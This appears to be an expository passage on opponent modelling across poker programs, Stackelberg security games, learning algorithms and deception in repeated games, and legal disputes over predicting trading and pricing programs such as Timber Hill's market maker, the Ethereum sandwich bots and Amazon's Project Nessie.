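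### When the record has gaps

Restricted responses use the same confidence p for the whole model, even though the modeller may have thousands of observations of one situation and none of another. Johanson and Bowling tested this with an overly aggressive program based on one called Orange. With fewer than about 100,000 observed games, giving more weight to the model made the response less profitable and easier to exploit.

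A million games of the target playing itself were useless for building a restricted response, because the target never entered many of the situations that a different opponent would force on it. The same number of games against a simple program that never folded worked much better, because that program took the target into every situation the target's own policy allowed it to reach. Playing the simple program against the target was therefore a crude form of query access.

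Their remedy, the *data biased response*, sets the confidence separately for each situation. One version uses

confidence = P_max · n / (s + n)

where n is the number of observations in that situation, P_max is the most the modeller will ever trust the model, and s controls how fast trust grows. With s = 1, one observation gives half the maximum and nine give 90%. With no observations, confidence is zero and the modeller prepares for the worst.

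A similar version, in which confidence rises linearly until the tenth observation, gave useful responses with anywhere from 100 to a million games of data, even when that data came from self-play. The data biased responses made modest gains, winning between about 2 and 20 mb a game from this target. No policy limited to the same simplified game could win more than 28. With 1,000 games or fewer, the responses did only slightly better than equilibrium play.

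All these experiments let the modeller see the target's cards even after a fold. The program in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) never uses the hidden cards. It starts from an equilibrium policy and looks for departures from it in the target's public actions. If an equilibrium player would raise half the time and the target raises only 30% of the time, the program assumes that the target raises with its best 30% of hands. To avoid overreacting to small samples, it adds five imaginary observations of equilibrium play to each situation. In this example, three raises in ten chances give an estimate of 37%, and 30 in 100 give 31%.

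The program played an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of a 3,000-hand match, then switched to a best response that it recomputed every 50 hands. Each match was played twice with the same cards and the seats swapped, which cancels much of the luck. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand.

| Opponent | Equilibrium play throughout | Switching to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always raises | 791 | 1,391 |
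| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

These are large gains from very little data, but Ganzfried and Sandholm deliberately chose the three named programs from among the worst performers in recent competitions. Errors in the model also led to some large losses. Against the opponent that always raises, winnings fell for several hundred hands after the switch. On hand 1,006, the program raised on the last card with a nearly worthless hand because the model predicted that the opponent would fold its weak hands, but the opponent raised again. The program's own equilibrium play had rarely produced such a raise, so it had hardly any evidence of how this opponent would respond.

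### When exploitation is safe

A modeller that departs from equilibrium can lose if the target changes its play, perhaps after deliberately misleading the modeller. Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that risking only past winnings doesn't make this safe, because those winnings may be luck. Their 2011 conclusion that no one can exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game in expectation was too strong, and they returned to the question in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

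Safe exploitation is possible when the target makes *gifts*, which are mistakes that lose on average even to an equilibrium player. The modeller can keep an account that starts at zero. After each hand, it works out what its policy would have earned on average against the target's actual play, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the account. For the next hand, it chooses a policy whose exploitability is no greater than the balance. The balance cannot fall below zero, so the modeller expects to earn at least the value of the game over the whole match.

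Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because a uniformly random player averages zero against every move. The account never grows, so a modeller that keeps this guarantee can't exploit even an opponent who always plays rock. In poker, a player who folds when there is no bet to match usually makes a gift, because folding gives up the chance of winning the pot and saves nothing. Folding a very strong hand to a bet is also a gift, but the modeller doesn't see the hand. To keep the guarantee, it has to assume the opponent held whichever cards make the mistake smallest, so it can't count many of the gifts it receives.

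A further problem is that practical programs don't start from an exact equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023), a different paper with the same main title, therefore requires only that an adapting player do no worse than the worst case of its original policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a similarly relaxed standard. This seems sensible for a program in use, but it gives little protection if the original policy was already easy to exploit.

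### A target that changes

Southey and colleagues assumed that the target's policy stays fixed, though they called this assumption unrealistic. A common remedy is to give old hands less weight because recent hands are more relevant, but there are fewer recent hands to learn from.

Suppose a target raises about half the time in some situation, and this frequency drifts by one percentage point every 100 times the situation occurs. If the modeller averages the last N occasions, sampling error contributes 0.25/N to the mean squared error. The average is also out of date by about N/2 occasions, which contributes (0.0001 · N/2)². The combined error is smallest at N ≈ 370, where the typical error is about 3 percentage points. The typical error rises to 5 points if the modeller uses only the last 100 occasions, and to 10 points with the last 2,000.

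The error stays at about 3 points however many old hands the modeller has stored. If the target drifts ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 80 occasions and the error rises to about 7 points. A particular situation may occur only once in many hands, so even 80 occasions can take a long time to collect.

### Near-equilibrium play as a defence

Like the uniformly random rock-paper-scissors player, an equilibrium policy doesn't have to be kept secret in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. But it passes up most of the profit available from weak opponents. The near-equilibrium program in the first table won 93 mb from A60, while the best response won 2,170 mb.

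This defence is available in heads-up limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016) report in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that a program called Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015, with a policy that takes up 11 terabytes and took over 900 processor-years to compute. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of their chips, is much larger, with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Its leading programs computed near-equilibrium policies for much smaller versions of the game and translated them back to the full game.

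Lisý and Bowling measured how exploitable poker programs are with a method called *local best response*. It tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the target could hold. After every action, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the target would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results. If a program bets all its strong hands and a third of its weak ones, and the two are equally common, a bet means a strong hand three times out of four. Knowing the target's policy therefore helps to reveal its cards. The method then picks the most profitable action on the crude assumption that nobody will bet again. Since this is a legal way to play, its winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

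| Program | Loses at least (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The first four figures are estimates, with margins of error of up to about 160. In their matches against each other, the top three programs of the 2016 competition were separated by fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind a hand, so tournament results did not reveal these weaknesses. Act1 was the hardest of the four to exploit, but it had lost to Slumbot.

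Much of the weakness came from treating different cards as the same. A program that distinguished every combination of cards avoided this, but it could consider only a few bet sizes. It lost at least 2.403 big blinds a hand when its opponent bet other amounts.

An opponent at the table couldn't have run this test, because it requires the target's probabilities for every hand the target might hold. It was possible here because the developers of Slumbot and Act1 had agreed to make their programs available. The figures measure how much these programs depended on secret policies, not how much an outsider could have learned from play. The general method was public, which would at least have helped a rival know where to look for weaknesses. The programs date from 2013 to 2016, and others have since beaten top professionals at no-limit hold'em.

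### Recent programs and language models

Ganzfried (2025) argues in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited effectiveness in games with hidden information, such as poker, and that existing methods fail a simple consistency requirement. In the usual statistical sense, an estimate is consistent if it approaches the truth as data accumulate, so failing this requirement would be a more basic fault than needing too many hands.

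*AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to process the history of many hands. The agent made significant gains against hand-written opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium policies. Hand-written opponents tend to have large and regular weaknesses, so the gains against them are weaker evidence about opponents that play well.

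*Game Arena* (2026) tests how language models adapt to each other in heads-up no-limit hold'em. The organisers tell each model to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit its opponent. They also reveal both players' cards after every hand, including folded ones, to speed up opponent modelling. Hidden folded cards are the main obstacle to modelling opponents in ordinary poker, so a model that adapts quickly here may adapt much more slowly there.

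Language models have also shown habits that an opponent could exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a trained program called Solly played a small version of Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. Solly won 55% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3. Both o3 and the older GPT-4.1 calculated probabilities for the unknown digits, bid by a deterministic rule, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. An opponent who worked out such a rule could infer something about a model's digits from each bid and could bluff more often. Both models are several generations old, and their successors may play differently.

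## Payoffs inferred from an opponent's responses

The poker modellers estimated how often a target bets, calls or folds. A modeller can sometimes learn more from far fewer observations by inferring the target's payoffs. If the target always takes the action that gives it the highest payoff, its payoffs determine its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that have never come up.

The usual setting for this is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and chooses a reply. Airport security works roughly like this, since an attacker can watch the patrols for weeks and learn how often they cover each terminal, though not where they will be on a given day. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) mentions ARMOR, a system that Los Angeles International Airport used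 to place road checkpoints at random and to choose routes for dog patrols. To calculate the best patrol, though, the guard (the modeller) needs to know what each outcome is worth to the attacker (the target).

### Finding the switching point

Suppose a guard covers one of two terminals each day, A with probability p and B otherwise. An attack on a covered terminal earns the attacker nothing, while a successful attack is worth 7 at A and 3 at B. The guard doesn't know these values. Attacking A earns 7(1 − p) on average and attacking B earns 3p, so the attacker chooses A when p is below 0.7 and B when it is above.

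The guard can find this switching point by always committing to the middle of the interval that must contain it.

| Commitment | Chance of covering A | Terminal attacked | Switching point lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | B | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | A | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | A | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.7002 | B | 0.6992 and 0.7002 |

Each reply halves the interval, so ten commitments narrow it to 1/1024 of its original width. The guard then knows that the attacker values A between 2.32 and 2.34 times as much as B. It can't tell whether the values are 7 and 3 or 70 and 30, and it knows nothing about how the attacker makes decisions, but neither affects where the attacker will strike.

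If the guard loses 10 whenever an attack on either terminal succeeds, it loses 5 a day on average by covering the two equally. With p at 0.6992, the attacker still chooses A and the guard's average loss is only 3.01. Just above 0.7, the attacker switches to B, which the guard covers only 30% of the time, and the average loss jumps to 7. The guard therefore needs to know the switching point precisely and keep p below it.

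The search needs only ten observations, but each one is an attack. It also relies on every reply being correct. An attacker who misjudges its best option one time in ten gives ten correct replies only about 35% of the time, and a single wrong reply can permanently send the search into the wrong half. The guard could repeat each commitment several times, but this would mean more attacks.

### Larger games

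With more than two patrols, a commitment is a list of probabilities, one for each patrol. For three patrols, it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each of the attacker's options is the best reply in one region of the triangle. The regions meet along straight lines, where the attacker is indifferent between two options. Once the guard knows these lines, it can compute its best commitment quickly by solving one standard optimisation problem for each of the attacker's options.

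Letchford and colleagues find the boundaries in two stages. The guard first tries random commitments until it has a point in every region. It then runs the halving search along lines between points with different replies, which gives it points on the boundaries, and enough of these points determine each boundary completely. For m patrols and n options for the attacker, the number of commitments is at most of the order of

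(n log n)/ε + m · n² · L

where L is the number of bits of precision and ε is the share of all possible commitments that fall in the smallest region. The first term can be enormous. If some option is the attacker's best reply to only one commitment in a million, random search needs about a million tries to find it.

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, avoid this by searching the corners of the regions. The two-terminal game shows why this helps. Imagine that the attacker has a third option that is best only in a window one millionth wide around p = 0.7. Twenty halvings shrink the interval at the edge of A's region to less than a millionth, so its upper end must fall inside the window, and the attacker's reply there reveals the option. In larger games, a small region could be hiding at any corner, so the method checks them all. The bound becomes

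m · n² · L + n · C(m+n, m)

where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n. The second term, which counts the corners, grows slowly if either side has few options and very fast if both have many.

| Patrols | Attacker's options | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 660 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,860 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,847,560 |
| 20 | 20 | about 2.8 trillion |

No method can avoid exponential growth in every game. Peng and colleagues construct a game in which one of the attacker's options is best for the attacker only near a single corner, and each way of choosing half the patrols gives a different possible corner. With 20 patrols, there are 184,756 possible corners. The guard knows all the other payoffs, but each commitment can rule out only one corner. Similarly, each game against the automaton with a secret opening ruled out only one sequence. The guard can't ignore the hidden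 option, because the guard would gain far more if the attacker chose it than if the attacker chose any other.

Real patrol problems are easier because protecting a terminal only makes it less attractive to attack. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) used the structure of such security games to learn the best patrol with a polynomial number of queries. Peng and colleagues put that bound at about n^6.5 · L for n sites and reduced it to n³ · L. Doubling the number of sites multiplies the old bound by about 90 and the new one by 8.

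The improvement comes from replacing the search through corners with a single test. If the attacker currently prefers site 1, the guard protects site 1 as heavily as it can without making another known site more attractive, and leaves the sites that have never been attacked unprotected. If the attacker still chooses site 1, it would not prefer any of those unprotected sites anywhere in the region where site 1 is the most attractive known site. Working out this test can take a lot of computation, but it needs only one attack.

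Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found that the method of Peng and colleagues relied on some unrealistic assumptions. It let the guard decide what an indifferent attacker would do, and it excluded games with very small regions or coinciding boundaries. It also ignored how many digits it takes to write down a commitment. A randomly chosen point can lie so close to a boundary that the halving search takes a number of steps exponential in L. Bacchiocchi and colleagues choose their random points from a finite grid instead and accept a small probability ζ of failure. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound is

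n² · (m⁷ · L · log(1/ζ) + C(m+n, m))

The formula is polynomial as long as either m or n is fixed, and it no longer needs those assumptions. But m⁷ is ten million for ten patrols, so the formula is more useful as a guarantee about growth than as an estimate of how many attacks a guard would have to observe.

### Targets that learn

All these methods assume that the target knows its own payoffs and immediately gives its best reply. Many programs learn from experience instead, and theorists usually judge them by their *regret*. In this context, regret is the difference between what the target earned and what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by everyone else. (The bounds for opponents of unknown memory length used a different comparison.) A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the other players do. A common example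 is *multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge, which plays each action with a probability proportional to

exp(η × the action's total payoff so far)

where η sets how fast it learns.

The halving search fails against such a target because the target's replies depend on past rounds. Suppose action A earns the target 0.5 more per round than action B, and the modeller can pay the target to choose B. After 200 rounds without payments, A is 100 points ahead. The modeller then offers 0.7 a round for B, which makes B better by 0.2 a round. B needs 500 rounds to catch up, and until then the target will mostly keep playing A. A modeller who looked at only the first few replies would conclude that A was worth at least 0.7 more than B.

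In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) get around this with a method that works for any no-regret learner, even if the modeller doesn't know which algorithm it uses. The modeller first offers a payment of 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for each action in proportion to how often the target played it, then adjusts all the payments to keep their total the same. Payments fall for the actions the target prefers and rise for the ones it avoids, until on average they cancel out its preferences. In the example, the payments average 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B, and the difference of 0.5 is what the modeller wanted to find.

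If the target has m actions and its regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the method learns its payoffs to within ε in a number of rounds of the order of

(m³ + C²m²)/ε²

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, which is about 262,000 for C = 1 and a precision of ε = 1/1024. The airport attacker's switching point could be found to the same precision in ten rounds because each of its replies depended only on the current commitment.

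When there are several learners, the modeller studies one at a time and pays the others to follow instructions. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the size of the game, but that size doubles with each added player who has two actions.

Some of the target's preferences stay hidden even with unlimited data. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting earns a player 2 more if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. Adding 10 to the target's payoff whenever the other player defects leaves both differences unchanged, so if the target is a no-regret learner, the modeller can't distinguish the new game from the original by watching it play. But in the new game the target prefers mutual defection, worth 11, to mutual cooperation, worth 3. The modeller can therefore predict the target's moves without knowing whether the target would fear or welcome a threat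 to defect.

Paying a learner is a much stronger form of access than watching it or playing against it, and the total cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier results showing that a modeller able to influence a learner only through its own moves may be unable to recover the learner's payoffs unless it knows how the learner works or can assume that the game is well behaved. When payments are possible, the modeller can use the recovered payoffs to steer the learners towards the outcome it prefers. In the long run it does as well, after subtracting the payments, as if it had known their payoffs from the start.

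A modeller can also choose a good strategy before it knows the target's payoffs. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) consider a modeller that has k possible payoff functions for the target and a probability for each. The modeller publicly commits to a learning algorithm. The target, which knows the algorithm and its own payoffs, then plays the sequence of moves that maximises its payoff.

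Arunachaleswaran and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as a menu of the long-run outcomes that a target could bring about by playing against it. The modeller designs the menu so that the outcome each possible target likes best is also as good as possible for the modeller. If the target departs from the menu, the algorithm switches to a safer way of learning. If the modeller considers only no-regret algorithms, it can compute the best menu in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of possible targets, k. If it also considers other algorithms, the time their method takes grows exponentially when both the game and k are large.

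This resembles type-based reasoning but is less vulnerable to a list of candidate payoffs that omits the real ones. A no-regret algorithm keeps its guarantee against every opponent, including one whose payoffs the modeller never considered. It also meets Kerckhoffs's standard, because the analysis assumes that the opponent knows the algorithm.

### False replies

An attacker who knows that the guard is searching for its switching point can give false replies. In the two-terminal game, it could act as if the terminals were worth almost the same by attacking A at the first commitment and B at the other nine. The guard would then conclude that the switching point is between 0.5 and 0.501, and settle on p = 0.5.

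The false replies earn the attacker about 4.8 less over the ten commitments than honest ones would have. But afterwards it earns 3.5 a day instead of 2.1, so it makes up the loss by the fourth day. The guard loses 5 a day, the same as if it had covered the terminals equally without observing anything.

Like the learner that mistakes tit-for-two-tats for tit-for-tat, the guard may never notice its error. Its model is wrong only between 0.501 and 0.7, a range it no longer has any reason to try, and if it did, the attacker could lie again. Letchford and colleagues rule out such lies by assuming that the guard faces a new attacker each round, or one that cares only about the current round. That may be reasonable for unrelated opportunists, but a single organised opponent has good reason to think ahead.

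*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies how a follower can best mislead a leader in this way. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the follower can do this without knowing the leader's payoffs in advance. It can find its best manipulation with a polynomial number of queries by observing which commitments the leader considers optimal, so it is also modelling the leader.

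A target can also exploit a modeller that only counts past moves. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies such targets. In one example, which amounts to a coin-guessing game, the target secretly shows heads or tails each round. The modeller wins 1 from the target for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, or sits out for a tiny but certain gain. It always chooses whatever would have earned the most against the target's past moves.

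The target alternates tails, heads, tails, heads. When tails has appeared once more than heads, the modeller guesses tails and the target shows heads. When the counts are equal, the modeller sits out. The target therefore wins 1 every second round. If it had instead announced a fixed probability of heads in advance, it would have earned nothing, because the modeller would have either sat out or guessed the more likely side.

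Ahmadi and colleagues call this extra profit over the best announced strategy the *deception bonus*. Some games have no bonus, for example those where one action is always best for the modeller, because no history can lead it to choose another. In other games the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues also show how a target can learn to deceive a counting modeller without knowing the modeller's exact rule.

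A no-regret modeller would not keep losing the coin game, since always sitting out would have done better. But when the players' interests are not directly opposed, ordinary no-regret learning isn't enough to protect a learner from manipulation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a learner can be safe only if it meets a stricter standard, *no swap regret*. This standard requires that, across the rounds in which the learner played any given action, no other action would have done noticeably better.

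### When a correct model is not enough

Even a modeller with a perfect model of a learner may be unable to work out how best to play against it. Anyone who knows a multiplicative-weights learner's payoffs and learning rate can calculate the exact probabilities of its next move. But each of the modeller's moves also affects all the learner's later moves, so the modeller has to compare whole sequences of moves, and with two possible moves and 100 rounds there are about 10³⁰ of them.

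Playing the best reply each round can earn a player much less than it could get. In another game from Ahmadi and colleagues, a player who does this against a counting opponent earns 1 a round. If every second round it instead makes a move that earns nothing, the opponent keeps switching to an action that gives the player a large payoff in the rounds between. If that payoff is 10, the player averages 5 a round.

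Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no algorithm running in time polynomial in the number of rounds T can always find a near-optimal sequence of moves against a known multiplicative-weights learner, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In some games, any such algorithm falls short of the best possible total by at least cT, where c is a positive constant, so the modeller loses at least c per round on average, however long the game lasts.

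The proof uses the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Assos and colleagues build games in which finding the best moves against the learner also means finding a nearly shortest tour. They start from a version in which every distance is 1 or 2, where getting within about 0.19% of the shortest tour is known to be NP-hard. The resulting gap is small, so the proof rules out an efficient method for nearly perfect play in every game, but a modeller might still find an efficient method that does almost as well. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a stronger result for the cruder counting opponent, showing that it is NP-hard to guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff.

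In the hard games, the number of available moves also grows with the number of rounds. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, solve the problem for zero-sum games with two moves on each side. In these games, a single number summarises the learner's entire memory, and after t − 1 rounds it can take only t values. A game of 100 rounds therefore has 5,050 situations instead of about 10³⁰ sequences of moves. The best play repeats in a fixed cycle, except for a short stretch at the end.

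Larger games can be easy if they have enough structure. Assos and colleagues mention repeated auctions, where researchers have found efficient strategies that let a seller take nearly all the value from a buyer who uses a standard no-regret algorithm. In games without such structure, the modeller can use a fixed commitment. Guo and Mu cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, this earns at least the Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner. Once the modeller knows the learner's payoffs, it can compute that commitment quickly. The hardness result therefore protects the learner only from losses beyond those the best fixed commitment would cause.

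## Trading and pricing algorithms predicted by rivals

Trading and pricing programs respond to other people's moves, and outsiders can make money by learning to predict the responses, often without inferring a program's payoffs or solving for the best long sequence of moves. Three disputes of this kind have reached the courts, so they are better documented publicly than most commercial conflicts. But courts mainly decide whether the conduct was lawful, so the records are more precise about the money than about the accuracy of the predictions.

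### Timber Hill's market maker

Timber Hill, a unit of the US broker Interactive Brokers, used a program as a *market maker* on the Oslo stock exchange. Throughout the day, the program offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and the company aimed to earn the difference. A market maker has to adjust its prices in response to trades, because someone who buys a lot of shares may know that they are worth more.

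Two day traders, Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen, independently noticed a weakness in these adjustments. According to Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), they could see orders and trades on the exchange, and after trading they received confirmation that Timber Hill was on the other side. In some thinly traded shares, the program changed both its prices after every trade, however small, even if the trade used up only part of its offer. The traders never saw the code and only assumed that a computer was setting the prices.

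A small trade moved the price as readily as a large one, so the traders could move it cheaply. They bought a fairly large block of shares, made several small purchases that pushed the program's prices up, and sold everything back to the program. They also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. A round usually took a few minutes. The method worked because few other people were trading these shares, though the traders sometimes lost money.

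Nobody recorded how many trades it took to discover the pattern. The best evidence is Larsen's account, which Information Age took from a Norwegian newspaper: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." This is plausible for a fixed rule, since seeing a large trade and a small one produce the same price change is already good evidence that size doesn't matter. The rock-paper-scissors player that favoured rock took hundreds of rounds to identify because its moves were random.

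Prosecutors charged Veiby with using the pattern 42 times and Larsen with using it 30 times, all between November 2007 and March 2008. Before brokerage fees, Veiby made 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442, which is between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance. In its own investigation, the exchange examined well over 100 cases, according to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation for Norway's financial regulator.

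| Court | Date | Veiby | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo District Court | October 2010 | 120 days, suspended; 165,000 kroner confiscated | 90 days, suspended; 105,000 kroner confiscated |
| Borgarting Court of Appeal | October 2011 | Acquitted | Acquitted |
| Supreme Court | May 2012 | Acquittal upheld, 3–2 | Acquittal upheld, 3–2 |

The traders used only ordinary orders, without hacking or making false statements. The case was legally difficult because they made money by causing the price changes they had predicted. Predicting the program's response would have earned them nothing if they had only watched.

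All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the conduct fell within the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation. The small purchases gave a misleading signal about demand, and the resulting prices were artificial. It was no defence that the trades were real or that the prices lasted only minutes. The court cited an EU ruling on a case where someone held a share at an artificial price for one second.

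Three judges nevertheless voted to acquit, and the judge who wrote their opinion said she had done so with doubt. Under Norwegian law, a court can decline to punish conduct covered by the wording of an offence if the legislature didn't mean to punish it. Expert witnesses and many market participants considered the traders' methods generally accepted. The traders had acted openly and on a small scale. They had also usually bought less than the full amount on offer, so other investors had little reason to conclude that the share was underpriced.

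The majority also considered what owners of trading programs can expect. Part of ordinary trading is anticipating what others will do. A company may reasonably choose an imperfect program and accept some losses to people who adapt to it, because a better program could cost more than it saves. The majority was reluctant to use criminal penalties to limit how other investors adapt to a program's pattern.

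The two dissenting judges saw no legitimate reason for creating an artificial price only to profit from it. They thought the traders should have told the regulator about the weakness. They also doubted that only Timber Hill had been harmed, since price swings in one of the shares had affected derivatives sold by the bank DnB NOR, whose head of derivatives had contacted the exchange several times.

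The dissent also rejected the argument that Timber Hill was just a bad trader who deserved to lose. A human would soon have noticed the steady losses and stopped, but the program carried on for months without anyone responsible for it noticing. This is a fair criticism of the traders' argument, but the owner could easily have protected itself by checking for repeated losses in the same few shares. Timber Hill eventually stopped the program from adjusting its prices after every trade regardless of size, which removed the weakness, so the company no longer had to rely on nobody finding it.

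### The Ethereum trading bots

The second case involved far more money, but prediction explains less of what happened. Ethereum is a blockchain platform, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Proposed transactions usually wait in a public queue before someone adds them to the ledger in a batch called a *block*. Some traders run bots that scan this queue for large purchases. When a bot finds one, it buys the same token (a unit of cryptocurrency) just before the customer does and sells it just afterwards. The customer's purchase pushes the price up, so the bot profits and the customer pays more. Traders call this a *sandwich attack*.

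Anyone can observe these bots, because the ledger records every completed transaction. Their basic policy is also easy to describe. When a queued purchase is large enough to move the price, they buy first. In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from several such bots in 12 seconds.

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to LexisNexis, prosecutors told the jury that the brothers had plotted for months. They also alleged that the pair used test transactions to learn what attracted the bots. Accounts of the final ruling, such as UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*, report eight lure transactions. The brothers used those eight to trap the bots, so we can't infer from them how many interactions it took to learn the bots' behaviour.

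The brothers also ran a *validator*, a computer that takes turns with others to propose the next block. Normally, an intermediary called a relay keeps a block's contents hidden until the validator signs a commitment to publish it unchanged. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains that when their validator's turn came, the brothers signed an invalid commitment. The relay's software didn't check it properly and released the contents anyway. The brothers then published a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the lures with large sales. The bots paid high prices for tokens that were then almost worthless.

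The lures worked because the brothers could predict that the bots would try to sandwich them. But if the relay had kept the block hidden, the brothers would probably have been victims of a sandwich attack, paying inflated prices for tokens they did not want. Once the relay released the block, they could read what the bots would buy and no longer had to predict it. The $25 million can't sensibly be divided between prediction, which brought the bots' money into the block, and the software flaw, which let the brothers take it.

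The bots' owners could have reduced their losses without any more secrecy by limiting how much a bot would spend on a token that hardly anyone else was trading. The bots also depended on a relay that someone else ran, and the most direct remedy was for that relay to check commitments properly before releasing a block.

The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted other traders in an unregulated market where everyone was trying to do the same. Their lawyer, Daniel Marx, told the jury they "took on risk and enjoyed tremendous success", as IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports. Prosecutors replied that the law against lying to get people's money also applies on Ethereum. The jury couldn't agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. One juror said they had struggled to find the right legal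 standard.

On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person who receives it, and she found none. *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, sets out her reasoning on the two supposed lies.

According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors argued at one hearing that replacing a lure purchase with a sale was a deception. Clarke ruled that traders who submit a transaction to the public queue don't promise the bots that it will appear in a particular place in a block. She pointed out that they don't agree to a sandwich attack either.

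The second was the invalid signature. Prosecutors had treated a validator's signature as a promise to publish a valid block. Clarke ruled that they hadn't proved this, since a signature could equally be a commitment to publish the block or pay a penalty. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about one ether, a tiny fraction of their gain. Clarke also found that the false parts of the signature could not have influenced the relay, because it never checked them.

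The relay's failure to check the signature made the scheme possible and also helped to defeat the fraud charge. If the relay had checked, it would presumably have rejected the signature and nobody would have lost money. At least under this offence, an automated system that doesn't check signatures may therefore have less legal protection than one that does.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

In the third case, Amazon is the modeller and its alleged targets are other online stores. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and a group of states sued the company in 2023. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* quotes the FTC's central allegation about a secret algorithm code-named Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Nessie identified products where it predicted other stores would follow Amazon's price increases, and that Amazon used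 it to take more than $1 billion from American shoppers.

Shops publish their prices, so a retailer can observe its rivals continuously. It can also change its own price and see which rivals follow, which gives it a form of query access. If the FTC is right, Amazon learned that some stores followed its price increases on some products. In its allegation, the FTC does not say how often Amazon's predictions were right or how many price changes it took to learn the pattern.

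A made-up example shows what such predictions could be worth. Suppose a retailer buys each of its products for $18 a unit and sells 1,000 units of each at $20, for a profit of $2,000 per product. It considers raising the price to $21. If its rivals follow, it still sells 950 units and earns $2,850. If they don't, it sells only 400 and earns $1,200. The increase therefore raises its expected profit if the chance that rivals will follow is above about 48%.

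Now suppose that rivals would follow on 40% of the products.

| What the retailer does | Average profit per product |
|---|---|
| Keeps every price at $20 | $2,000 |
| Raises every price | $1,860 |
| Raises prices where a forecast that is right 80% of the time says rivals will follow | $2,176 |
| Raises prices exactly where rivals will follow | $2,340 |

Without a forecast, the retailer does best to keep its prices unchanged. Even a mediocre forecast makes selective price increases profitable, and mistakes do little damage because the retailer can lower a price again. In contrast, a modeller who defects to test whether an agent plays grim trigger cannot undo the test, because a grim trigger player never cooperates again after a defection.

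A store may have little reason to stop a rival from predicting its prices. The bots and Timber Hill lost money to the people who predicted them, but a store that follows a rival's price increase can also earn more. It could become harder to predict by waiting a random time before following, or by sometimes not following, but it might then give up some of the profit from higher prices. If the FTC's account is right, shoppers bore the cost, and they had no control over either store's pricing.

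Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. According to the company, it used Nessie to stop its price matching from lowering some prices to unsustainable levels, and it abandoned the tool several years ago. The two accounts are partly compatible, because knowing which rivals will follow a price increase helps a retailer whether it wants to end a price war or raise prices generally. They differ on how Amazon used its predictions and how those predictions affected prices.

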